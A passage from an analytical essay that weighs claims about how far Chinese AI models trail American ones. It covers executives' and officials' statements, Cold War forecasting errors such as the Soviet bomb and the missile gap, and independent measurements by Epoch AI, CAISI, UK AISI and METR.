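American officials are the hardest audience to judge. A Chinese company that seems far behind may look less threatening, which was useful in a year when some of those officials wanted to keep Chinese models out of the American market. But Tsai, Lin and Liang all said that they were short of chips, and Tsai and Liang said that this was holding them back. If that's true, export controls are working, and American officials have a reason to tighten them. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare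 China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) identified compute as the one thing keeping China's top laboratories from catching up. If American officials believe that, it hurts a company that wants to buy Nvidia's chips.

Lee's account is more convenient for Chinese companies. He called the chip sanctions a "double-edged sword", The News International reported, and credited China's progress to firms that had learned to use their chips more efficiently. This supports Jensen Huang's argument against the controls, and both men would benefit if Washington accepted that argument.

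The admissions about chips are more credible than the estimates of the lead in months. Executives know how many chips they have and which experiments they had to cancel, and they had some reason not to tell Americans about either. They know much less about how good their models would be with ten times the compute. Ren Zhengfei's admission about Huawei's chips is similarly credible because he was describing his own products.

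Liang's minutes give less support to Huang's main argument, that selling chips to China keeps its programmers dependent on CUDA. According to Zhang, DeepSeek was already using its own programming language to reduce that dependence, and it expected the remaining problems with Huawei's software to be mostly solved within a year. DeepSeek works closely with Huawei and may be too optimistic. If DeepSeek is right, Huang's argument will be much weaker by the middle of 2027.

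## What government officials and advisers say

American officials were estimating how far behind a rival was long before AI became an issue, and we now know that two Cold War estimates were wrong. In 1945 the general who had run the atomic bomb programme thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, but it needed only four. Between 1957 and 1961, many officials and politicians believed in a "missile gap" that favored the Soviets, when the United States was ahead and the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles.

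### The Soviet bomb

Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and knew more of its secrets than anyone else. In the autumn of 1945 he gave three estimates of how long the Soviet Union would take to build one, according to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. He told the War Department in September that it could take as long as ten years, and the House of Representatives in October that it would take 5 to 20. In November he told the Senate that if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy, they would probably need 15 to 20 years, "more likely the latter". The Soviets tested their first bomb on August 29, 1949, just over four years after the first American test.

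Groves thought the Soviets would be slow because he controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, which was a secret, and because he doubted that a country wrecked by war could build a new industry. These obstacles did slow the Soviets more than anything else, but Stalin was willing to sacrifice the civilian economy to overcome them. Soviet spies had also learned a good deal about the American design. Groves knew more about the spying than anyone, yet he seems to have left it out of his estimates.

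Physicists who knew fewer secrets than Groves predicted more accurately when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. Leo Szilard told Congress it might take six years, and Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that it would take about five more. Groves knew mainly about the American programme, and that knowledge made him too confident about the Soviet programme, which he couldn't observe.

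More analysis did not improve the CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) recounts that in October 1946 American intelligence analysts predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 most likely, and they repeated that date five days before the first Soviet test.

In 1947 the analysts received a report from a source at a German chemical works that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. The only large-scale use for calcium that pure was making uranium metal, and the shipments implied a Soviet output of up to 60 tons of uranium a month. But the analysts believed prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviets had far too little ore for that. They also assumed that Western export restrictions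 were working. Anyone who estimates China's computing power by assuming that chip controls work could make a similar mistake.

The armed services had a stake in when the Soviets would get the bomb. The Air Force, which would carry America's atomic bombs, expected it early, while the Navy expected it late, perhaps because it feared that atomic weapons would make it obsolete. Groves may have overestimated the industrial problems because he specialised in huge construction projects, a bias that comes more from expertise than from self-interest. Nothing corrected these estimates until the Soviets set off their bomb.

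Gordin also noticed that people often said "five years". Some said it in 1945, 1947 and 1949, each time counting from the day they spoke. They also meant different things by having a bomb, such as a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. An estimated lag of six months can stay the same for years and be correct throughout, but a forecast is failing if the predicted event remains five years away as time passes.

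### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead between continents. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies then had to forecast how many ICBMs the Soviets would deploy, though they had very little evidence about production. The table combines the agencies' joint estimates, from the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), with the armed services' separate figures, from Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

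| Date of estimate | Who made it | Soviet ICBMs or launchers by mid-1961 |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Agencies jointly | 500 possible |
| February 1960 | Agencies jointly | 140 to 200 probable |
| 1960 | Air Force | About 200 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | About 50 |
| September 1961 | Agencies jointly | 10 to 25 in place at that time |

Even the last figure was a little too high. The Soviets had deployed two ICBMs by the end of 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

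The belief that the Soviets had a large missile force served several interests. It strengthened the Air Force's case for a bigger share of the defence budget, over which it was competing with the Army and Navy. It also helped John F. Kennedy, who said during his 1960 presidential campaign that the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us" in missiles. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, but told his son that the number didn't matter as long as Americans believed in Soviet power.

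The Air Force and Kennedy may have been sincere. The Arms Control Association considers their motives hard to establish, and notes that Kennedy had received official estimates that the agencies only later revised downwards. It puts some of the blame on people comparing the number of missiles the Soviets *could* build with the number America *planned* to build. Until January 1960, the Pentagon gave Congress no estimate of what the Soviets would probably do.

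Self-interest explains the differences between the services' estimates better than it explains the total error. A senator who distrusted the Air Force could have relied on the Army and Navy, which had no reason to exaggerate a threat that would bring the Air Force more money. That senator would have expected about 50 missiles instead of 200. This is much closer, but still at least twice the September 1961 figure. The rest of the error came from a lack of evidence. The analysts had reasoned, fairly, that seeing no launchers in a huge and secretive country didn't mean there were none.

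Better evidence settled the question. In August 1960 the first fully successful Corona spy satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane had. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported in 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing. By September that year the satellites had covered enough of the country to show that most of the suspected launch sites were not launch sites. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later called the missile gap a myth that had done the country great harm, in a recording played at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

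Even with perfect information, which country appeared to lead would have depended on the dates compared. The Soviet Union was quick to test an ICBM, but America had one ready for use in September 1959, about four months before the Soviets did. America therefore led in deployed missiles throughout the years of the supposed gap.

### Two warnings in 2021

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up to advise it and the president, approved its final report. The commissioners wrote that China could overtake America as the world leader in AI within a decade "if current trends do not change", according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021). In a covering letter, the heads of the NSCAI called China "an AI peer in many areas" and said it already led in some applications.

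Neither statement gives a lead in months. The first is a forecast for 2031 that assumes trends don't change. If China hasn't overtaken America by then, the commissioners can say that trends changed because the government took their advice, much of which was to spend more on AI.

Several commissioners came from companies that could expect some of that spending. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, chaired the commission, whose members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andy Jassy of Amazon. The government could hardly have got good technical advice without people like them. It faces the same difficulty in assessing missile threats, for which it often hires the firms that would win the contracts if the threat proved serious.

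Nicolas Chaillan went much further that October, just after resigning as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, partly in protest at how slowly the Pentagon was changing. "We have no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years," he told the *Financial Times*, adding that it was "already a done deal". DW's *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021) and many other reports repeated the remark.

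Within days Chaillan had partly withdrawn the claim. Raj Iyer, the Army's chief information officer, said it was "absolutely not true" that China led in military AI. Chaillan replied that he had never called the AI war lost, only said that America would lose it "if we don't wake up", according to The War Zone's *Ex-Air Force Tech Boss Eviscerates Pentagon For Already Losing The AI Race*. That is a conditional warning, like the commission's, and it's hard to reconcile with "done deal". Much of his evidence was also about problems other than an American lag in AI. He complained that the Pentagon put inexperienced officers in charge of its computer systems, that some government cyber defences were at "kindergarten level" and that Google was unwilling to work with the military.

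Both men had interests to defend. Iyer was responsible for the Army's own technology. Verdict reported that Chaillan was listed at the time as the founder of Prevent Breach, a cybersecurity company that sold to federal agencies. Another company he founded, Ask Sage, came to supply AI to 16,000 government teams before BigBear.ai bought it, according to Virginia Business. Such businesses benefit from alarm about the Pentagon's technology. But Chaillan also made enemies among potential customers, and someone who believed what he said might well start a company to fix the problem.

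### Eric Schmidt changes his mind

Schmidt gave his estimate of "two or three years" in a Bloomberg interview on May 7, 2024 (Barinka, Hyde and Alba, 2024, *Eric Schmidt on buying TikTok*). He thought China was ready to win if it could get the hardware, but that a shortage of chips was holding it back. His estimate therefore depended on export controls continuing to work.

By November, Schmidt thought that limiting China's hardware had stopped working. He told a Harvard audience that it had "worked for a while", but that Chinese firms now made powerful chips of their own and seemed to have put together enough of them. The Harvard Crimson reported that he said America was falling behind, and the paper itself referred to China's "newfound lead". CEOInterviews quotes Schmidt as saying, more cautiously, of the Chinese models that "it looks like they've caught up or they're very close behind".

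Taken literally, the two estimates would mean that China made up at least two years in six months. More likely, the first estimate was too long, as Schmidt has more or less admitted, or the second was too short. He had named the models that changed his mind, so others could check them. But his explanation is weaker than his observation, because a strong Chinese model doesn't show that its developer used Chinese chips. DeepSeek, for one, was using Nvidia's.

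Schmidt later returned to Harvard and said China might fall behind because its companies couldn't raise enough money, Chang reports in *Schmidt says China's AI ascent is losing lift as capital thins*. In November 2024 he had partly credited government subsidies for China's progress. Conditions may have changed, but he gave a different explanation of what decides the race with each estimate: first chips, then subsidies, then private capital.

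Schmidt has large financial interests, which don't all give him the same incentives. While he chaired the commission, he was an investor in Radical Ventures, a fund that had backed the robotics start-up Covariant, and the commission's final report named Covariant as well placed to win its market. According to a report in the Sherbrooke Record, there was no sign he had broken any law or ethics rule, though government ethics advisers had said that some of his investments presented a conflict of interest. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, accused him of pursuing personal and business ties with China's AI industry while warning Washington about it. He also founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works on the rivalry with China and has more work when that rivalry is close.

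If fear of China leads the US government to spend more, his American investments may gain, though any Chinese investments may lose if it also leads to restrictions on dealings with Chinese companies. The new Chinese models explain the large change in his estimate between May and November 2024 better than these interests do, since he presumably had most of the interests in both months.

### Short for models, longer for chips

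In April 2024, Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, told CBS's *60 Minutes* that the advanced chip in Huawei's latest phone was "years behind what we have" (Hawkins and Diaz, 2024, *Huawei's 7-nanometer chip breakthrough is 'years behind what we have'*). She was responding to critics who took the chip as a sign that export controls were failing. Her department had written the controls, so she was also defending her own record. A lag of years was consistent with what Schmidt said about AI as a whole a few weeks later, but it doesn't show that the controls caused the lag, because China was already behind in chip-making when they began.

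David Sacks gave the Trump administration's best-known estimate of the US lead over China, "three to six months" for models, in June 2025, while speaking in Washington to customers of Amazon's cloud business. CIO Dive reported him saying that a year earlier people had believed in "such a lead on China that we could pretty much do whatever we wanted". He thought this belief had led to too much regulation. At the time, Congress was considering whether to pressure states not to enforce their AI laws for ten years.

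He estimated a longer lead in chips. On June 20 he put Nvidia "something like one-and-a-half or two years ahead" of Huawei, according to Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition* (2025). This falls within the one to two years that the White House had given when it clarified his speech. The two leads can differ because China can train good models on weaker chips, or on Nvidia's.

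Sacks was less consistent about smuggling. *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled* (Alper, 2025) reported that, in the speech to Amazon's customers, he said AI chips came in racks eight feet tall that weighed two tons and "don't walk out doors". Yet later in June he warned that China had become adept at evading export controls, according to The Japan Times. He may have been thinking of methods other than smuggling. But if China was evading the controls by any route, its progress was weaker evidence of what it could do without American technology. Jensen Huang made nearly the same joke about smuggling six months after Sacks's speech and had to abandon it a year after that.

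Sacks kept working as a technology investor while he advised the president. He sold some holdings, including shares in Amazon and Meta, but he and his firm, Craft Ventures, still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public (2025). He worked under ethics waivers that Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called a "sham". Most of the companies he and his firm invested in would probably gain from lighter regulation of AI, so his argument in the speech matched his financial interests, but it's less clear what they would gain from Nvidia's sales to China.

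The same month, Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025 and would deliver most of them inside China. But he also told legislators to avoid "a false sense of security", because China was "catching up quickly", according to Bloomberg's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025).

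The combination suited Kessler's agency, which could say that its controls were working and that it still had work to do, but it may also have been accurate. His number is one of the more useful claims by any official because it has a unit, a company and a year, so later production figures could prove it wrong.

### Lead claims and the chip sales

The administration's public case for selling chips to China relied little on the short lead in models. Officials talked more about how old the chips were and how good Huawei's had become.

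In July 2025, as the administration prepared to license the H20 again, Sacks called it a "deprecated chip". He said America should keep its best chips from China but compete with Huawei for customers, according to *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025). "Deprecated" compares the H20 with Nvidia's newer products, but a Chinese buyer would compare it with the other chips on sale in China, and an old Nvidia chip can still be the best of those.

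Kessler's figure supports both sides of the argument over H20 sales. If Huawei could make only 200,000 chips, Nvidia had a good chance of winning Chinese customers whom Huawei couldn't supply. But each H20 would also add more to China's computing power than if Huawei could make millions. His department allowed the sales about a month after his testimony, so his estimate didn't prevent them.

In May, the Commerce Department announced the decision to drop the AI Diffusion Rule. In June, Sacks publicly cited Huawei's progress in support of that decision. Because his June figures came after the announcement, they are a poor example of a claim about AI lead times changing policy, though he may have made the same argument in private beforehand.

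After President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow the sale of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, the House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to dispute the reasoning. The letter cites a Bloomberg report headlined "Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains". If the report was right, a belief about how close Huawei had come to Nvidia contributed to the decision. That reasoning would fit an administration that wanted to weaken Huawei by having American companies compete in its home market.

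The committee answered that the comparison with Huawei left out "aggregate compute", the total computing power available to a country, in which China remained far behind. It also cited a report that Huawei's own chief executive thought America was exaggerating the company's achievements. Both sides could be right about the facts, because Huawei might build a system that nearly matches one of Nvidia's and still be unable to make many of them. They drew opposite conclusions because the administration was focused on Nvidia's competitor, while the committee was focused on how much computing power China would have.

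Within days, Sacks himself doubted whether the plan would work. "They're rejecting our chips," he said of China, citing news reports, according to Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). If China wouldn't buy the H200, allowing sales could do little to hold back Huawei. The administration went ahead anyway, and in January the bureau moved to case-by-case review, which suggests that Huawei's progress wasn't the only reason for the decision. The government was to receive 25% of the proceeds, and Huang had met the president five days before the announcement.

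Opponents of the sales used Chinese developers' pessimism as evidence in Congress. On January 14, 2026, a witness from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Chinese developers "openly acknowledge" falling further behind in computing power. The testimony relied on the conference in Beijing four days earlier (FDD, 2026).

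The witness's evidence was a little weaker than it sounded. Lin Junyang's forecast of 20% rested partly on the shortage of compute, but Tang Jie's remark about a widening gap referred to models rather than compute. The witness also quoted Yao Shunyu on China's difficulty in producing chips, though Yao had been optimistic about China's chances overall.

On June 11, 2026, the day of the Senate hearing that Huang declined to attend, former Trump administration official David Feith testified to the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. He said that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027 and that export controls deserved much of the credit (Feith, 2026).

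We can compare Feith's ratio with Sacks's lead in time only by assuming a rate of progress. If the best chips doubled in power every year, a factor of five to eight would equal a lead of 2.3 to 3 years. If they doubled every eight months, the lead would be about 1.5 to 2 years, which is what Sacks had said a year earlier. So Feith's number sounds much larger but may describe nearly the same gap. His forecast of 17 times does contradict the view that Huawei is catching up, although it depends on both companies keeping to their published plans.

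The ban on Blackwell-class chips that Congress was close to passing in December 2026 sets its limit by product and date, and doesn't use any of these estimates of how many months China was behind. By then the Senate debate had moved on to smuggling and whether Huang had told the truth about it.

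## What independent measurements show

Outside testers mostly put the best Chinese models of early and mid-2026 between four and eight months behind the best American ones. This range is much narrower than the one executives and officials gave. Because the testers publish their methods, we can often work out why two of them disagree. They can test only models that companies have released, so they measure the release lag.

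### How Epoch AI turns scores into an index

No single test can track AI for long. Models soon get nearly everything right on an easy test, while every 2023 model would have scored near zero on a test hard enough to separate today's models. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It links the tests through models that have taken more than one. If ten models all did worse on test B than on test A, then B is harder, and Epoch can compare a model that took only B with one that took only A.

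For each test, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve showing the score to expect from a model of a given capability. In its simplest form the curve is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and s sets how steeply the curve rises. On an invented test with D = 150 and s = 0.2, models with capabilities of 140, 150 and 160 would score 12%, 50% and 88%. The fitting procedure selects the values that together best match all the real scores. A model's index value means little except in comparison with another model's.

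### How the index becomes a lag

To compare the United States and China, Epoch AI lists the models that had the highest score in their own country when they came out. It drops the first model on each list because its data start in January 2023 and those two were probably not at the frontier. For every day, it takes the best Chinese score so far and finds the last day on which the best American score was no higher. The lag is the time between those two days. Scores within one point of each other count as equal.

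On this measure, which Epoch published in January 2026, Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in those years was American. The lag grows by a day each day until a Chinese model reaches the next American level, then drops. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

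The scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 let us apply the same rule to a newer model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6:

| Model | Country | Release | Index value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | November 18, 2025 | 153.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | April 20, 2026 | 151.6 |

K2.6 was either five months or more than eight months behind the best American models, depending on where the count starts, and both figures are correct. The top American score jumped from about 150 to 153.5 when Gemini 3 Pro came out, so it was never at 151.6, K2.6's score. Epoch counts from that release, which gives five months. The longer figure counts from the release of GPT-5, the nearest older American model, which K2.6 only just beat.

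The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for K2.6, 148.4 to 159.3, includes the central estimates for GPT-5 and for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after K2.6. Some of that uncertainty is probably common to all the models, which would make their order more reliable than the ranges suggest. Epoch also recalculates old scores as new results come in. In January's table, DeepSeek's V3.2 was 2.2 points below OpenAI's o3, and Epoch noted that no Chinese model had yet passed o3. In May's table the two were 0.8 points apart, close enough to count as equal, though neither model had changed.

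Epoch's newest average, the four-month lag since January 2026 mentioned earlier, is for open-weight models from any country. Edwards and Emberson (2026) note in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that this is slightly longer than the three months Epoch found for January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch says the gap between open and closed models closely resembles the gap between China and America, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Yet over nearly the same years, its averages were three months for open-weight models and seven for Chinese ones. This is presumably partly because American companies, particularly Meta, also published open-weight models, which shortened the open-weight lag but not the Chinese one.

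### The American government's tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests Chinese models. It is part of the Commerce Department, which has a stake in the results because its Bureau of Industry and Security writes the export controls, and a long Chinese lag makes those controls look successful.

In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. That November, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still trailed the leading American models. Its best-known figure came the following spring, when CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the larger of the V4 models, was about eight months behind. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

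| Test | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience | Expert scientific reasoning | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 74 | 79 | 81 |
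| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32 | 46 | 71 |

V4 scored within six points of GPT-5.5 on all five mathematics and science tests, but more than 30 points behind it on the tests in the last three rows. An estimate of the lag based only on the top of this table would be very short.

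CAISI combined the results with a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that:

chance of solving the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

This is the same kind of curve as Epoch's, applied to single tasks, with the same steepness for each. CAISI then rescales the capabilities so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

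To estimate V4's lag in months, CAISI compared it with older American models and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. By CAISI's reading, the scores DeepSeek published would have put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek itself estimated a longer lag than that, of three to six months.

CAISI's estimate may differ from Epoch AI's partly because they count lag differently. If V4 equals GPT-5, Epoch's rule would put it about five months behind, rather than CAISI's eight, because no American model clearly beat GPT-5 on Epoch's index until Gemini 3 Pro.

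CAISI weighted its five fields equally. The nine tests in the table include three for mathematics but only one for abstract reasoning, ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 did badly. If CAISI had used only those nine, ARC-AGI-2 would have counted three times as much as each mathematics test. The full calculation used 16 tests, so the real imbalance may be smaller. Equal weights are reasonable, but a company that mainly wants help with science would give science more weight and find a shorter lag.

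Some critics distrust CAISI as a tester. A commenter in the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* read the results as showing that DeepSeek had tuned V4 to public tests, then offered a less charitable reading, in which the US government had found that American models did best on tests only it could run. That description fits PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, but not ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to a private foundation, or the hacking challenges, which are public. The commenter also pointed out that a tester can unintentionally bias results by looking harder for faults in the set-up when a favored model does badly.

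CAISI took some precautions against bias. It chose its tests before it saw the results, ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. It also published a finding favorable to DeepSeek, that V4 cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. These steps don't rule out bias, but an agency determined to make China look weak would probably have left out the cost comparison.

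### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's next long assessment suggested a shorter lag, of six months instead of eight. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. It performed similarly to Opus 4.6, which was just over four months old, in cybersecurity. The shorter lag may be partly due to a change in the tests, since the new assessment left out abstract reasoning, one of V4's weakest areas. GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 on PortBench.

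Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a slightly smaller gap. According to NDTV, it found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, and that the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute isn't neutral, since Britain is an American ally, but the British government has no American chip rules to defend.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month after GLM-5.2. Within a day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's ranking of text models. Arena shows people two answers from unnamed models and asks which they prefer. scaling01 said Opus 4.8 was 49 days old and warned against concluding from such results that China had caught up.

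A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave a very different impression. When tested on attacking 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the most capable models gained the ability to run any code in 20 cases on average, while K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

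These results don't contradict Arena's, because a model can write answers that people like and still be poor at hacking. They are also less complete than CAISI's earlier work, because the institutes tested K3 only on cybersecurity and based its overall cyber score on a single test. The institutes switched off some safeguards on the American models to measure their maximum capability, and the public versions would refuse some of these tasks. K3 still performed clearly better than GLM-5.2, which averaged 11 steps in the network attack.

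The institutes gave no lag in months for K3, but several commentators did. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, estimated that K3 had cut the gap to perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated the gap at four months or more, most likely six. These are informed guesses rather than measurements, though both commentators had studied the published scores.

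### Why a gap in points is not a gap in months

Edwards and Emberson compare the open-weight models' 8-point gap on Epoch's index with the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months. Epoch AI puts the frontier's average pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year. At that pace, 8 points would take about seven months, but Edwards and Emberson measured a lag of four months.

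The gap in points compares the follower with today's leader, while the lag in months counts back to when the leader was at the follower's level. When GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days after Kimi K2.6, the gap between K2.6 and OpenAI's best model grew from 6.1 points to 7.7, but the lag grew by only three days. Jumps in the frontier probably also explain part of the difference, because a lag counted from when the leader jumps past the follower will tend to be short.

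Percentages are harder to interpret, because a test has a maximum score. Suppose the leader scores 90% and the follower 70%, and a year later they score 98% and 94%. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 4, but the leader had little room left to improve, and the follower may be as many months behind as before. Stanford's AI Index has reported a similar change. According to Scientific American, the best Chinese models were nearly 20 percentage points behind on one widely used test in 2023, and by the 2025 edition the American lead in quality had disappeared. Neither that finding nor the similar one in the 2026 edition shows that the time lag had fallen to zero.

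The same caution applies to the estimate by Bloomberg's research arm that Chinese models were 6% behind in June 2026. The gap was 9% in May and averaged 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). GLM-5.2 came out in June, so one model may account for most of the drop from May.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has nothing like a thermometer, on which each extra degree means the same amount of additional heat. A rise from 140 to 150 points on an index may be a bigger or smaller improvement than a rise from 150 to 160, and no test can determine which. This is a good reason to measure leads in months rather than points. To find the date on which one model matched another, we only need to know which is better, and tests are much better at ranking models than at measuring the distance between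 them.

### How much capability a few months represent

Months have a drawback too, which is that a month of fast progress covers more ground than a month of slow progress. The nonprofit METR measures progress with time horizons, which scaling01 also uses. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains. In its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If a follower travels the same path as the leader, then:

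leader's time horizon ÷ follower's time horizon = 2^(lag in months ÷ 3.6)

METR estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on its newest tasks. The last column shows what that would imply for a follower.

| Lag | Ratio of time horizons | Follower's time horizon if the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 5 months | 2.6 | 10 hours |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 7 hours |
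| 8 months | 4.7 | 6 hours |
| 14 months | 14.8 | Under 2 hours |

If the lead is three months, Chinese models can handle tasks that take about two working days, compared with about one day if the lead is seven months.

In 2025 METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months, so a seven-month lag meant a ratio of only 2. As the doubling time shortens, a country could stay seven months behind and still see the ratio nearly double. thezvi made the same point about K3 when he wrote that the lag was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now".

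The table is only a rough conversion. METR's tasks are mostly software, and a Chinese model that is seven months behind overall may be further behind or closer on those. The doubling time is also uncertain, and using scaling01's figure of about four months reduces the ratio for a seven-month lag from 3.8 to 3.4. A model that can handle tasks four times as long isn't four times as useful. How much the extra length helps depends on the employer, because some have mostly short tasks and others find only the longer ones worth handing over.

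### The main sources of error

Companies know what is in the public tests, and they can train a model on similar questions until it scores well without getting much better at anything else. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) suspected this of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which had excellent scores but seemed brittle outside the tests. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but CAISI found a similar pattern in Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard programming tests. On PortBench, which Z.ai couldn't have trained for, it solved 42%, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 60%.

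SPAR, a research programme in AI safety, compared 194 scores that companies had reported with independent results for the same models. The companies' scores were five percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. This bias should therefore roughly cancel out when both sides report their own scores, but it won't when someone compares a Chinese company's own score with an independent score for an American model. SPAR's comparison can't settle whether Chinese companies tune their models more for public tests, because a tuned model will do well on a public test no matter who runs it.

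Smaller choices by the tester also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics problems when CAISI left out Z.ai's recommended instructions. In July 2026 CAISI published two scores for the same model on the same hacking test, first 21% and then 24%. thezvi noted that Moonshot had reported all of K3's scores at maximum effort, which typically used far more computation than the American models needed for similar tests.

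Unreleased models bias lags measured by release date, but we can't be sure in which direction. The online post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* put the gap in April 2026 at under two months, because Kimi K2.6 had slightly outscored Opus 4.6, a February model, in one public ranking. The post then argued that the true gap was about six months, because Anthropic already had its stronger Mythos model in-house in February, while Moonshot had probably released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. The claim about Moonshot is a guess. Outsiders can be more confident when a company announces a model before releasing it. OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so counting from the announcement adds four months to any lag behind o3.

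The measured gap depends most on which skill is tested. When SPAR's researchers measured the gap between the two countries with three different metrics, the longest result was nearly five times the shortest. An average of such results may not describe the gap for any particular use of AI. The hacking results, on which K3 was well behind, are more relevant to someone worried about cyberattacks, while the web design ranking, which K3 led, is more relevant to someone choosing a model to design web pages.

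All of these estimates also rest on few events. Epoch's average includes a value for every day since 2023, but that value changes course only when a company releases a record-setting model, so hundreds of daily values may depend on a handful of releases. One strong model released three months early can noticeably shorten the average. Trends are even harder to establish. CAISI's overall estimate fell from eight months to six between two models, but two estimates are too few to tell whether the lag is shrinking or varying around seven months.

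### The gap in computing power

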